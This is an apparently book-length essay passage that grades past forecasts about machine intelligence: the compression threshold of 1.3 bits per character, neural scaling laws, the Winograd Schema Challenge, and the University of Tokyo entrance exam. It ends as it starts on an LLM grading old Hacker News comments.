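A computer normally uses 8 bits (zeros and ones) to store an English character. A compression program saves space by giving short codes to likely texts and long codes to unlikely ones. If a model gives a text the probability P, the ideal code is log₂(1/P) bits long. A text with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/512 takes 9. Dividing by the number of characters, n, gives bits per character:

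H = (1/n) × log₂(1/P)

P is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to each character, given the characters before it. Suppose the text so far is "Roses are " and the next three letters are "red". A program that uses only letter frequencies might give the "r" a probability of 1/16, the "e" 1/4 and the "d" 1/8. The product is 1/512, so the word takes 9 bits to encode, or 3 bits per character. A program that has learned that roses are usually red might give each letter a probability of 1/2. The product is 1/8, so the word takes 3 bits, or 1 bit per character.

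Mahoney's *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* describes arithmetic coding, a method for turning a program's predictions into codes. The method assigns each possible text an interval between 0 and 1 whose width equals the text's probability. The compressor stores the shortest binary number inside the text's interval. Wide intervals contain short numbers, so probable texts get short codes. The decompressor makes the same predictions, rebuilds the intervals and finds the one that contains the number. The code is within one bit of the ideal length for the whole text. Conversely, a compressor that stores a text in 9 bits in effect assigns it a probability of 1/512.

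### Shannon's guessing game

People are good at predicting text, so their performance is a natural target for a machine. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured it in his 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*. He reduced English to 27 symbols: the 26 letters, ignoring case, and the space. A reader saw the start of an unfamiliar passage and guessed the next symbol until the guess was right. In one passage of 102 symbols, the reader guessed 79 on the first try and needed more than five guesses for only eight.

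For the main experiment, Shannon took samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and let the reader consult a dictionary and tables of letter frequencies. With 100 letters of context, the reader's first guess was right 80 times in 100 and the second guess 7 times. Shannon then imagined that the reader had an identical twin who would always make the same guesses. The twin could reconstruct the passage from just the list of how many guesses each letter took. The list therefore contains all the information in the text, and since most of its entries are 1, it takes few bits to store.

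Guess counts can't give an exact figure, because they don't show how confident the reader was. If pᵣ is the share of symbols that took r guesses, the information per character, H, lies between two limits:

Σ r(pᵣ − pᵣ₊₁) log₂ r ≤ H ≤ Σ pᵣ log₂(1/pᵣ)

A two-letter language shows why. Suppose a reader's first guess is right 80% of the time. If the reader was 80% sure every time, each letter carries 0.72 bits. If the reader was certain 60% of the time and considered both letters equally likely the other 40%, the first guess would still be right 80% of the time, but the average would be only 0.4 bits per letter. The formulas give exactly these two figures as the limits. For English, Shannon's limits were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

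The lower limit holds only if readers guess in the best possible order. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) gives the example of a reader who deliberately guesses wrong first on a perfectly predictable text. The formula then gives a lower limit above zero, even though the text contains no information. In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on the next letter, which measures their confidence directly, and found an upper limit of 1.3 bits. Mahoney thinks this is too high because people overrate unlikely outcomes, and his own simulations of the guessing game suggested about 1 bit. A threshold of 1.3 bits is therefore a lenient standard for matching human prediction.

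### Mahoney's argument for the threshold

Mahoney wanted to replace the Turing test, whose results depend on the judges, with one that anyone could repeat in minutes. The best compressor he tried in 1999 averaged 1.87 bits per character on English text reduced to Shannon's 27 symbols, so the threshold for passing looked far away.

His main argument starts from a program that knows the exact probability of everything people might write. It could answer any question q by choosing an answer a with the probability

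P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q)

where qa is the question followed by the answer. A person would give each answer with the same probability, so a judge could do no better than guess. Mahoney added that a machine could fool judges with a worse model. Judges who misjudge how other people talk will make mistakes in its favour, and the machine can play safe by always giving the commonest answer. He concluded that compression is a stricter test than Turing's.

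The argument works for a perfect model, but 1.3 bits per character is far from perfect if English contains about 1 bit per character. The program then uses 0.3 bits more than necessary on every character, or 30 bits on a reply of 100 characters. Given a human reply of that length, an ideal judge who knew both sets of probabilities would typically find that a person was about a billion (2³⁰) times more likely than the program to write it. Real judges are much less perceptive, but Mahoney's argument does not show that 1.3 bits is low enough to fool them.

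He had some experimental support for a weaker claim, that better compressors use more of what readers know. He scrambled a Thomas Hardy novel by swapping pairs of words, pairs of phrases, or letters within words. Scrambling made the novel harder to compress, especially for the better compressors. They evidently used the order of words and phrases as well as spelling.

Mahoney's trend forecast came from his doctoral research. In *The Cost of Natural Language Modeling*, he plotted more than 30 published language models by size and score and compared the pattern with Shannon's range. He estimated that matching people would take between 10⁸ and 10¹⁰ characters of training text, and judged that the AI problem was "close to being solved", but gave no date. He also warned that the trend was hard to see because so many different researchers had built the models.

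### Reaching 1.3 bits

In 2006 the AI researcher Marcus Hutter began offering money to anyone who could beat the record for compressing the first 100,000,000 bytes of Wikipedia. The rules add the size of the decompression program to the size of the compressed file, since a contestant could otherwise hide the whole text inside the program. According to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, Alexander Ratushnyak won for the second time with an entry of 14 May 2007 that came to 16,481,655 bytes. A byte is 8 bits, and nearly every character in the file takes up one byte, so the score was

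16,481,655 × 8 / 100,000,000 = 1.319 bits per character

*Text Compressor 1% Away From AI Threshold* (Baldrson, 2007), posted on the news site Slashdot, announced that compression was "within 1% of the threshold for artificial intelligence" and that the next winner would probably reach human performance. Ratushnyak submitted the first entry below 1.3 bits per character on 22 April 2009. An improved version, dated 23 May, won the prize with 15,949,688 bytes, or 1.276 bits per character.

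Baldrson's forecast came true, but it was an easy one. It required only a 1.4% cut in compressed size, and all four winners of the original contest beat the previous record by more than 3%, so any new win would almost certainly have fulfilled it.

| Text | Program | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| *Alice in Wonderland*, 27 symbols | boa (1998) | 1.87 |
| 100 million characters of cleaned Wikipedia, 27 symbols | paq8h (2006) | 1.40 |
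| 713 million characters of cleaned Wikipedia, 27 symbols | paq8h (2006) | 1.22 |
| 100 million bytes of raw Wikipedia | paq8hp12 (2007) | 1.319 |
| The same | decomp8 (2009) | 1.276 |
| The same | phda9 (2017) | 1.223 |
| A billion bytes of raw Wikipedia | nncp, a transformer (best as of March 2026) | 0.86 |

Mahoney's trend forecast did well. Ratushnyak's programs learned mainly from the file they were compressing, so 10⁸ characters, the bottom of Mahoney's range, was enough to get below 1.3 bits per character. But the range was far too low as an estimate of the text needed for AI. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that did well in the Turing test trials of 2025, was trained on about 15 trillion words and pieces of words. This is nearly 7 × 10¹³ characters, almost 7,000 times the top of the range.

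Extending a line through the prize results would have given a much worse forecast. Between March 2006 and May 2007 the record fell from 1.466 to 1.319 bits per character. At that pace it would have reached Shannon's lower limit of 0.6 by the end of 2012, but it was still 1.223 in November 2017. The early gains came from a one-time step, adapting an existing program to Wikipedia.

The 2007 program, paq8hp12, predicted each character by combining the outputs of many simpler predictors and adjusting their weights as it ran. It took about nine hours to compress the file and could restore it exactly. It could not hold a conversation, translate a sentence or answer a question about the articles it had compressed. Mahoney wrote that none of the common types of compressor modelled text beyond the level of words. To explain this, a reader of Baldrson's post suggested that good prediction needs either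 a lot of knowledge about the world or a lot of statistics drawn from it, and that the two aren't equally useful.

### Whether the choice of text rescues the claim

Someone defending the link claim could object that the contest used the wrong text. Shannon's readers saw only lower-case letters and spaces, while the Wikipedia file also has capitals, punctuation, tables, links and page-layout code. About 75% of the longer file now in use is clean text, according to the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*. Mahoney estimates that capitals and punctuation add about 0.25 bits per character, but layout code lowers the score because it is repetitive and easy to predict.

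In *About the Test Data*, Mahoney measured the net effect in 2006 by reducing a billion bytes of Wikipedia to Shannon's 27 symbols, with numbers spelled out so that "20" became "two zero". Most of the best compressors scored within 3% of their results on the raw file. One of them, paq8h, compressed the cleaned text to 1.22 bits per character. A program had therefore passed the threshold on Shannon's alphabet about three years before Ratushnyak passed it on the raw file, so the claimed link between compression and intelligence fails sooner when the alphabets match.

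The table shows another problem with a fixed threshold, which is that the result depends on the length of the text. paq8h scored 1.40 on the first 100 million characters of the cleaned text, which fails Mahoney's test, but it passed on the longer file because it had more text to learn from. *Alice in Wonderland*, which Mahoney used in his 1999 tests, has only about 135,000 characters.

A defender could still object that people might predict an encyclopedia better than a biography of Jefferson, which nobody had measured when Mahoney wrote his rationale for the benchmark. But his 1999 paper also calls a machine intelligent "if it predicts text as well as a human". That version of the claim avoids the problem, because testing it requires people and machines to predict the same text.

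*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people with language models at guessing the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in text from web pages. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for the language model GPT-3. A model more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3 also beat all sixty people. Practice didn't help much, since the seven people who played for about five hours scored between 26% and 32%.

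Part of the gap comes from the tokens, which often split words in unexpected places. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words, the gap narrowed considerably. In a second experiment, they showed people the real next token beside one that a small model had picked, asked how likely each was, and used the answers to estimate a human score comparable to bits per character. People again did worse than fairly small models, such as a large version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. The estimate assumes that everyone would give the same probabilities and bet optimally, which Shlegeris and colleagues admit is questionable.

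If these results are even roughly right, machines were predicting web text better than people by about 2019. But GPT-2 could write a plausible paragraph and then soon became incoherent, and in 2022 language models were still generally thought to be worse than people at answering questions and writing code. The link claim is therefore false in this version as well.

### "It is possible that brute force alone would be sufficient"

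A language model can generate text as well as compress it, so a reader can see what kind of prose goes with a given compression score. *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Martens and Hinton, 2011) describes a network that scored very close to Mahoney's threshold, at 1.31 bits per character on machine-learning papers it hadn't seen in training. Starting from the word "Recurrent", it wrote "Recurrent network with the Stiefel information for logistic regression methods" and continued in the same way. The text was meaningless, although the network spelled nearly everything correctly and usually closed the brackets it had opened.

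Recurrent networks were hard to train at the time. Sutskever and colleagues used a new training method and a new design, in which each character changes how the network updates its running summary. In their first comparison, on the machine-learning papers, a small network with the new design scored 1.56 and an ordinary one of about the same size scored 1.65. They then trained larger networks, with 4.9 million adjustable connections, on eight graphics processors for about five days per collection of text. On Wikipedia, the large network scored 1.60. The best earlier method of its kind scored 1.66, and a version of PAQ, the family of programs behind Ratushnyak's entries, scored 1.51 even without its dictionary.

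The paper makes its own link claim. Simple regularities, such as "milk" often coming soon after "cow", help a program up to a point. After that, Sutskever and colleagues wrote, any improvement "must result from a deeper understanding of the text's meaning". They didn't say what score marks that point, so no result could refute the claim. If a program improved without seeming to understand anything, someone could reply that it hadn't reached that point yet.

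The conclusion of "Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks" (2011) says that if networks with "millions of units and billions of connections" could be trained, "it is possible that brute force alone would be sufficient" to achieve "an even higher standard of performance". It adds that this would take considerably more computing power.

In hindsight this looks like a remarkable forecast of large language models, but it is very hard to score. Read literally, "it is possible that" could be refuted only by a proof of impossibility. A grader who treats the phrase as a probability has to invent the number, and that choice determines the score. If the event happened, 20% gives a Brier score of 0.64, 50% gives 0.25 and 80% gives 0.04. Treating the sentence as a flat assertion, as Kott and Perconti did with hedged military forecasts, would give a perfect 0, but it would credit the forecasters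 with a certainty they didn't express.

The condition is also hard to score because it refers to much larger networks of the paper's own design, and researchers built their networks with billions of connections in other ways. The forecast is void if only that design counts. If any neural network counts, the condition was met and performance did improve, though "brute force alone" leaves out the transformer, which was a new idea as well as a reason to use more computing.

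Sutskever and colleagues pointed in the right direction when few people were looking there, but their remark made no claim that a grader could mark wrong. Their own results gave only modest encouragement, since training on a much larger collection of Wikipedia text improved the network's score only from 1.60 to 1.55.

### Power laws for prediction error

A forecaster who wanted something firmer than "possible" needed a curve. In December 2017, half a year after the transformer paper, Hestness and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, published curves for several kinds of task. Their language models were still recurrent networks. They trained models on larger and larger amounts of data and found that error fell along a power law:

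ε(m) ≈ α × m^β

Here m is the amount of training data, α sets the overall level of error, and β is a negative number that determines how fast the error falls. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so researchers fit a line to the measured points and extend it to make a forecast.

Most earlier theory had predicted an exponent β of −0.5 or −1. At −0.5, halving the error takes four times as much data. At −0.1, roughly the value researchers have since measured for language models, it takes about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as much. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) used such curves to estimate how much data each field would need to reach a chosen error, and found that language would need the most.

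With a β of −0.1, ten times as much text should cut the error by about a fifth. That is a good trend forecast, because it gives a number and could easily turn out wrong, but it doesn't cover whether the improved model will be able to translate a letter or write an essay. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) observes that the error curves showed a power law existed but could not be used to predict a particular model's error from its specification.

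Later research filled much of that gap. Liu restates a formula that researchers at Google's DeepMind fitted to transformers in 2022:

L − L∞ = 1070 / C^0.154

C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, L is the error per token (in nats, each about 1.44 bits), and L∞ is the error that would remain however large the model became. Using a hundred times as much computation roughly halves L − L∞, the part of the error that can be removed. Liu converts L∞ to about 0.54 bits per character. The same rough conversion gives 0.59 for GPT-4, just below Shannon's lower limit.

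The trend thus kept its general form when the field replaced recurrent networks with transformers. This is impressive because none of the language models Hestness and colleagues studied were transformers. The trend's persistence also explains why so many people later trusted the curves when deciding to spend large sums on bigger models.

### From lower error to particular abilities

Suppose someone in 1999 had given an 80% chance that a program would reach 1.3 bits by 2010, and a 90% chance that any such program could converse like a person. Together these imply at least a 72% chance of a program that could converse like a person by 2010. If a program reached 1.3 bits by then but no program could converse like a person, the trend forecast gets a Brier score of 0.2² = 0.04, where lower is better, and the link claim gets 0.9² = 0.81. The combined forecast gets 0.72² = 0.52, and a grader who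 saw only that score would not know how good the trend forecast was. If no program had reached 1.3 bits, the link claim could not have been scored, and nobody could have learned from the contest that it was wrong.

Liu's essay, which explains a forecasting method by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, contains a more careful link claim than Mahoney's. It treats a Turing test as a judge slowly collecting evidence. Each token gives an ideal judge, on average, L − L∞ of evidence, and the judge decides when the odds reach 10 to 1. The number of tokens a model survives is then

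T ≈ s × ln 10 / (L − L∞)

where s is how much slower real judges are than ideal ones. Liu estimated s at between 5 and 14 from an online game with two-minute chats. With s at 10, GPT-4 would last for about 150 words. To survive for the 4,000 words of a typical scientific paper, a model of the same kind would need computing worth about 200 years of the world's economic output. Liu concluded that the first artificial general intelligence would not be just a scaled-up GPT.

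The Turing test trials of 2025 fit this formula badly. GPT-4.5 won about twice as many games with the persona prompt as with the basic one, but the formula gives the same survival time for both, because it is based on the error the network reached in training and the network was the same. Liu's condition also matters, because developers added other kinds of training to plain text prediction. Even if the formula were exact, it would measure how long a model can pass for a person, and a program that proves a theorem no person could prove would do badly on that measure.

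An average over all text can also hide an ability almost completely. If a text of a million characters contains 100 sums with one-digit answers, a model that can't add gives each answer a probability of 1/10 and needs 3.3 bits to encode it, while a model that adds perfectly needs almost none. Learning to add therefore saves about 330 bits, which lowers the score by 0.0003 bits per character. The scores of Ratushnyak's winning entries of 2007 and 2009, neither of which could add, differ by more than 100 times that amount.

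The compression contests can now give capable language models poor scores. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* points out that the prize's rule against hiding text in the program shuts out modern language models. If its size were counted, LLaMa-3.1-405B would score about 6,500 bits per character on the billion-byte file that the prize now uses, compared with less than 1 for the winning compressors. The paper adds that after 20 years the contest has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI. It proposes instead scoring models on how well they predict future changes to Wikipedia, without counting their size. This would bring the measure closer to Mahoney's original test, which didn't count the size of the program either.

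Contest organisers no longer treat 1.3 bits per character as the threshold. The Hutter Prize organisers say that compressors have "already beaten by far Shannon's upper estimate", and they use his lower limit of 0.6 to suggest that people might compress the billion-byte file to 75 million bytes. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* lists results without applying the prize's limits on computing. As of March 2026, the best program there, a small transformer that also can't hold a conversation, had reached about 107 million bytes, or 0.86 bits per character.

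The direction of Mahoney's link claim has held up. Among models of similar design and training, those that predict text better usually do more, and the language models of 2026 got most of their knowledge by learning to predict text. In his rationale, Mahoney called it an open question whether a program could learn a language model from unlabelled text alone. He argued that it probably could, since a blind person can learn from other people that the sky is blue. He was largely right, which matters more than his being wrong about 1.3 bits. But the direction alone can't be used to predict dates. Forecasting when models will do sums requires measuring how well they do sums, and in 2017 language models were too poor at most such tasks for forecasters to have a useful curve to extend.

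## Forecasts of what text statistics could not do

Some experts had no trend to extrapolate, so they picked a task that people do by understanding what they read, and argued that a machine would need more than statistics from text to do it. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of this kind, the Winograd Schema Challenge. In the same year Japan's National Institute of Informatics began work on a program to pass the University of Tokyo's entrance exam. The institute gave up in 2016, when the program still had trouble interpreting the questions. Language models have since done very well on both tests.

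Each case combines a capability forecast, that machines will not pass, with a link claim, that passing requires understanding.

### The trophy and the suitcase

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one or two words. The best-known pair begins with "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." "It" means the trophy in this sentence, but the suitcase if "small" replaces "big". Levesque named the test after Terry Winograd, who in 1972 published a similar pair in which councillors refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence in one sentence and advocated it in the other.

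The swap defeats simple tricks. A program that always chooses the first noun, for example, is right for only one sentence in each pair. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so this program scores 50% on average, the same as guessing. The rules also exclude pairs that a program could solve by word association. In a sentence about a racecar zooming past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, a program could choose the racecar just because "racecar" is associated with "fast".

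In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern called their test "Google-proof". They wrote that access to a large collection of English text "would likely not help much", assuming that nobody had posted the answers on the Web. They believed that a program would need common-sense knowledge of space, time, emotions and much else. They thought the most likely way to succeed was to write this knowledge in a formal language and program the machine to reason with it.

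They also wrote that if statistical methods worked better, "so be it", and called the challenge "agnostic about this matter". But they added that programs using only statistics, without world knowledge or anything like reasoning, would not conform to "the spirit of the test". A grader could therefore treat a statistical success either as a fair pass or as a breach of the test's spirit.

Levesque and colleagues gave two versions of what passing the test would show. The stronger was that anything answering a series of these questions correctly is, with very high probability, "thinking in the full-bodied sense we usually reserve for people". They preferred the weaker version, that it is behaving in a way we would say shows thinking in people. The weaker version is almost impossible to refute, because any machine that gives the right answers is behaving in that way.

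### From 58% to 90%

The only contest was held in July 2016, with a $25,000 prize. To win, a program had to score at least 90% in each of two rounds and come within five percentage points of human performance. The first round had 60 problems with ambiguous pronouns, mostly taken from books and other existing texts, and the second was to use Winograd schemas. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that four teams entered six programs and none qualified for the second round. The best scored 58%, after the organisers corrected a punctuation problem in the input. Random guessing would score at least that high about one time in eight if every problem had two possible answers.

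The organisers planned another contest for 2018, but it ran only once and the sponsor has withdrawn, according to Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz's web page *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. Graders therefore have to rely on published results for a public set of 273 sentences. The table gives some of the results collected by Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-3 are all transformers.

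| Year | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rules and web searches | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Recurrent networks trained to predict text | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7% |
| 2019 | BERT, with extra training on pronoun problems | 72.5% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, with extra training on similar problems | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 88.3% |

In one study, people scored 92% on about half of these sentences, so RoBERTa was within two points of human accuracy. It might still not have won the prize, because it scored 87.5% on pronoun problems of the kind used in the contest's first round.

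The forecast that a large collection of text would not help much proved wrong within eight years. If "likely" means a probability of 75%, the forecast's Brier score is 0.75², or 0.56. RoBERTa had more help than ordinary text, because its extra training used more than 40,000 problems that people had answered. But GPT-3 came close to RoBERTa's score after seeing at most a few dozen examples.

Programming in the necessary knowledge, the approach expected to succeed, did badly. Most of the 2016 contestants had done this for the published examples, and Kocijan and colleagues report that their programs did no better than chance on new ones.

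### Leaked sentences

The 2012 forecast applied only if the answers were not on the Web. Levesque and colleagues themselves put more than 100 schemas online and gave the address in their paper. Later language models were trained on huge collections of web pages, so many of them were probably trained on the test. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that found 58.2% of the Winograd sentences in one large training collection and about 30% in another.

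Leakage makes a forecast hard to resolve because a high score can come from ability, memory or both. A simple calculation limits how much memory could explain. Suppose a program has memorised the answers to 58.2% of the sentences and guesses the rest. It would score

0.582 + 0.418 × 0.5 = 0.79

or 79%. To reach 90%, it would have to get about 76% of the unseen sentences right, far better than guessing.

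Unpublished sentences allow a cleaner check. One standard set of language tests includes Winograd schemas from a previously unreleased collection. The RoBERTa system that scored 90.1% on the public sentences scored 85.6% on these, and another system reached 89% on them in June 2019. The unreleased set has only about 145 sentences, so RoBERTa's 4.5-point drop could be partly chance. The forecast fails even on sentences that meet its condition, so leakage isn't a good reason to declare it void.

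People who write a test to resolve a forecast can prevent much of this trouble by leaving some questions unpublished. Davis wrote 60 more schemas in 2015 and never published them. A grader could still test a language model on them, but only once if the company running the model might keep the questions for later training.

### Did the programs use common sense?

High scores on unpublished sentences rule out simple memorisation but not other shortcuts. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested a RoBERTa model on sentences from which they had removed the information needed to answer. With both nouns removed, the trophy sentence becomes "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and nobody could say what "it" means. The model still chose the right noun 61% of the time. It scored 65% when given only the part of the sentence containing the pronoun, so some sentences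 evidently contain clues that their writers missed.

Elazar and colleagues also gave credit only when the model got both sentences of a pair right. Its score fell from 89.7% to 79.4%, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of that drop is expected, because a model that made its mistakes independently would score 0.897², or 80%. In a third and more damaging test, they rearranged the problems so that models could answer without extra training, and the models they tried did no better than chance under the stricter scoring. Those models had apparently learned much of what they needed from the practice problems.

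Rewording provides further evidence, since a reader who understands a sentence should also understand a paraphrase. Gevers and colleagues reworded problems from WinoGrande, a larger successor to the original test, so that the missing noun came at the end. All ten models in their main comparison did worse on the reworded problems. The accuracy of the largest, with 70 billion parameters, fell from 78% to 70%. On a sample of 100 original Winograd sentences, it fell from 88% to 66% after rewording.

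Memorization explains little of the WinoGrande drop. Gevers and colleagues found none of the problems in the training text of one family of models, yet those models also did worse on the reworded versions. The rewording also changed how the researchers scored answers, which they think may account for some of the drop. In the original problems they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the words after each noun, and in the reworded ones they compared the probabilities of the nouns themselves. The models they tested were well behind the best of 2025, so the result is weak evidence about language models in 2026.

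Successor tests have had mixed success. *WinoGrande* (2019) collected about 44,000 problems from online workers and used a program to filter out those that could be solved by word associations. People scored 94% and the best model 79.1%. By 2021 a model had scored 91.3%, and *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025) describes the test as less challenging for large language models than anticipated. Some WinoGrande problems were also poor. In one, the reader must decide whether tables or tablecloths were square, although the text has already mentioned "the square tablecloths".

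The *Concept-Reversed Winograd Schema Challenge* (2024) uses problems in which word associations point to the wrong noun. The concepts were selected because they caused a language model to answer wrongly, so that model's low score was a result of the selection. Models did much better when asked to restate each problem in more abstract terms first, which suggests that they had some of the necessary knowledge but did not always use it.

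The broad version of the link claim, that a program which passes has common sense in general, is false. RoBERTa passed in 2019 but could not have planned a simple everyday activity. That one counterexample refutes the claim, even if a later model that passes does have common sense. The narrow version, that a program needs to know something about sizes and containers to solve the trophy problem, is still open. It resembles Bar-Hillel's claim about the box in the pen, and failures on other tasks are little evidence for or against it.

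Testing a narrow claim requires many kinds of problems. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) evaluates systems on 11 collections of pronoun problems and concludes that no single collection gives a complete picture of how well a system generalises.

### "The test was flawed"

After the high scores, some researchers concluded that the test had been too weak. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) says that the test, like the Turing test, had weaknesses that a machine could exploit without human-level intelligence. There is good evidence for this. For example, a model could still answer after the sentences were ruined. But using this criticism to save the original forecast is a problem, because if every pass proves that the test was flawed, no result could count against the claim that machines can't do the task.

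A grader can check whether a flaw changed the result. For example, 37 of the 273 sentences can be solved by simple word association. This is a weak excuse for a failed forecast, because the RoBERTa model tested by Elazar and colleagues scored 89.7% with those sentences and 89.5% without them.

The timing of the objection also matters. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in an email that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and leave the problem of understanding unsolved. In 2013 the AI researcher Charles Ortiz and others suggested that programs should have to explain their answers. Nobody can fairly accuse them of changing the standard after the result, because they stated theirs years before. Hofstadter's warning was also a good forecast, though he expected engineers to build clever tricks for this one narrow problem. A general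 method of learning from text, plus some practice, succeeded instead.

In 2012, the AI researcher Craig Boutilier asked the people who proposed the challenge whether passing it would be enough to convince them that a system was intelligent. A forecaster who answers no before the test admits that passing is weak evidence of intelligence, while one who answers yes can't fairly say afterwards that the test was flawed.

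Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and Morgenstern, wrote that the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark but did not adequately test common sense, and that both claims about what passing it would show "turned out to be false". They did not use the flaws as an excuse. They thought the mistake was assuming that a machine must do a task the way people do. This is a change of mind about the link claim, and the forecast still counts as failed.

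A harder test therefore calls for a new forecast with its own date and probability. For example, a 2019 forecast that models would stay below 90% on WinoGrande for ten years would have been a new prediction, and it would have failed in about two years. Requiring explanations would be a reasonable new standard, but it would need a marking scheme. Kocijan and colleagues suspect that if they had required explanations from the start, they would have written about the difficulty of marking them.

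### A robot for the University of Tokyo

An entrance exam tests a broader range of abilities than a set of pronoun questions, and it is not designed to test machines. *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013), published in the National Institute of Informatics' *NII Today*, lists two targets for the Todai Robot project, a high score on Japan's national admissions test by 2016 and a pass in the University of Tokyo's exam in 2021. "Todai" is the university's Japanese nickname, and the robot was a computer program. The Japan Times (2016) gives the final deadline as March 2022, the end of the 2021 fiscal year.

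The program did best at world history. It scored 76 on one mock test, 30 points above the average, according to a magazine from the Government of Japan (2016). Noriko Arai, the project's director, credited this partly to several thousand examples of common-sense knowledge that her team had given the program, such as that people can't bring about events after they die.

*AI project shifting focus after robot flunks university exam again* (2016) reports that the program scored 57.1 in its fourth mock exam in November 2016, no better than the year before. It had improved in physics but got worse in mathematics. On the exam's scale, 50 is average and 10 points are one standard deviation, so the program beat about 76% of candidates if results follow a bell curve. Ryan General, writing for NextShark, puts it slightly higher, in the top 20%, and says the score was enough for more than 63% of Japan's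 universities. It was not enough for the University of Tokyo, and the team abandoned the attempt.

Arai said that AI was bad at questions that require "the ability to grasp meaning in a broad spectrum". In a 2017 talk, she said she was alarmed that the program could answer questions correctly without understanding anything, and that many schoolchildren also took in facts without understanding them.

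The remark that the program failed because it couldn't grasp meaning implies that the exam tests understanding, while the remark that it beat most candidates without any understanding implies that much of the exam doesn't. Both can be true if surface methods can answer only some of the questions, and reaching the University of Tokyo's pass mark requires answering some of the harder ones.

### What language models scored

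The Tokyo company LifePrompt has given ChatGPT the national test each year since 2024. In the subjects that applicants to one of the university's humanities programmes usually take, ChatGPT scored 66% in 2024, 91% in 2025 and 97% in 2026, according to IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan’s university entrance exams*. An applicant needed about 89% in 2026 for an even chance of admission to that programme.

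The university's own exam includes written answers, so LifePrompt had teachers from Kawaijuku, a large exam-preparation school, mark them. Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities’ entrance exams* reports that ChatGPT failed all of the university's exams in 2024. In 2026 it beat every human candidate. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores* reports that on the science stream that leads to medicine, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 503 out of 550 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 496, while the best human scored 453. In the humanities, ChatGPT scored 452 and the best successful applicant scored 434, according to Tokyo Weekender.

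Leakage is much less of a worry here than with the Winograd sentences, because examiners write new questions every year. Library Learning Space (2026) reported the national test results on 21 January, within days of the exam weekend, and LifePrompt had blocked access to search engines and other websites. The models had certainly learned from past papers, as human candidates do.

What Arai said about AI in 2016 was accurate, and she spoke in the present tense without giving a date. If we read her remarks as a forecast that no machine would pass, that forecast was false by 2026.

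GPT-5.2 lost only 47 of 550 points, so few marks can depend on an understanding it lacks. Either the exam can be passed at the highest level without understanding, or the model understands what it reads in whatever sense the exam requires. Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects* reports that the model's weakest subject in the national test was Japanese language, which fits Arai's view that reading is the hard part, though it still scored 90%. Someone who holds that the model understands nothing needs another test, and should say in advance what result would change their mind.

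### Scoring a goal that its owners gave up

The Todai project stopped five years before its deadline, and others later reached its goal with a different method. A grader can choose from at least three forecasts.

The goal failed if it is read as a promise by the institute. Although nobody was trying after 2016, the team stopped because the task was too hard, and a forecast of success is supposed to take difficulty into account. It would be right to call the forecast void if the government had cut off the money or an earthquake had destroyed the laboratory. If giving up also made a forecast void, forecasters could avoid every failure by giving up before the deadline.

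If the goal is read as a forecast that some machine would pass the exam by 2021, it was met late. ChatGPT failed in 2024 and came top in 2026, so the wait was probably 14 or 15 years instead of ten, a ratio of 1.4 to 1.5. The forecast also narrowly misses the 30% margin, which allows a pass from 2018 to 2024. The machine's method doesn't matter on this reading, because the goal specified only an exam and a date.

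The decision to stop also implied a forecast that more work along the same lines would not succeed by March 2022. Nobody can check what the team would have achieved with five more years, but the language models of early 2022 were still well short of the university's standard, and the first large success came from a method the project had not been using, so Arai was probably right to stop. Anyone who took her 2016 decision to mean that machines would not pass the exam for a generation was proved wrong within ten years.

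## Hacker News comments from 2015, graded by a language model

Most of the forecasts discussed so far survive because a publisher, journalist or researcher thought them worth recording. Internet forums also preserve predictions that nobody would have chosen to reprint. In December 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had a language model grade ten-year-old comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers and start-up founders. The model assigned thousands of grades in about an hour, but many were for comments that made no predictions, and its training data included text written long after the events.

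### How the project worked

In *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, Karpathy (2025) describes collecting the 30 front-page articles from each day of December 2015, along with every comment. A program sent each article and its comments to GPT-5.1 Thinking, which OpenAI had released in November 2025. The 930 queries cost about $58. The model could also browse the web, according to the project's home page.

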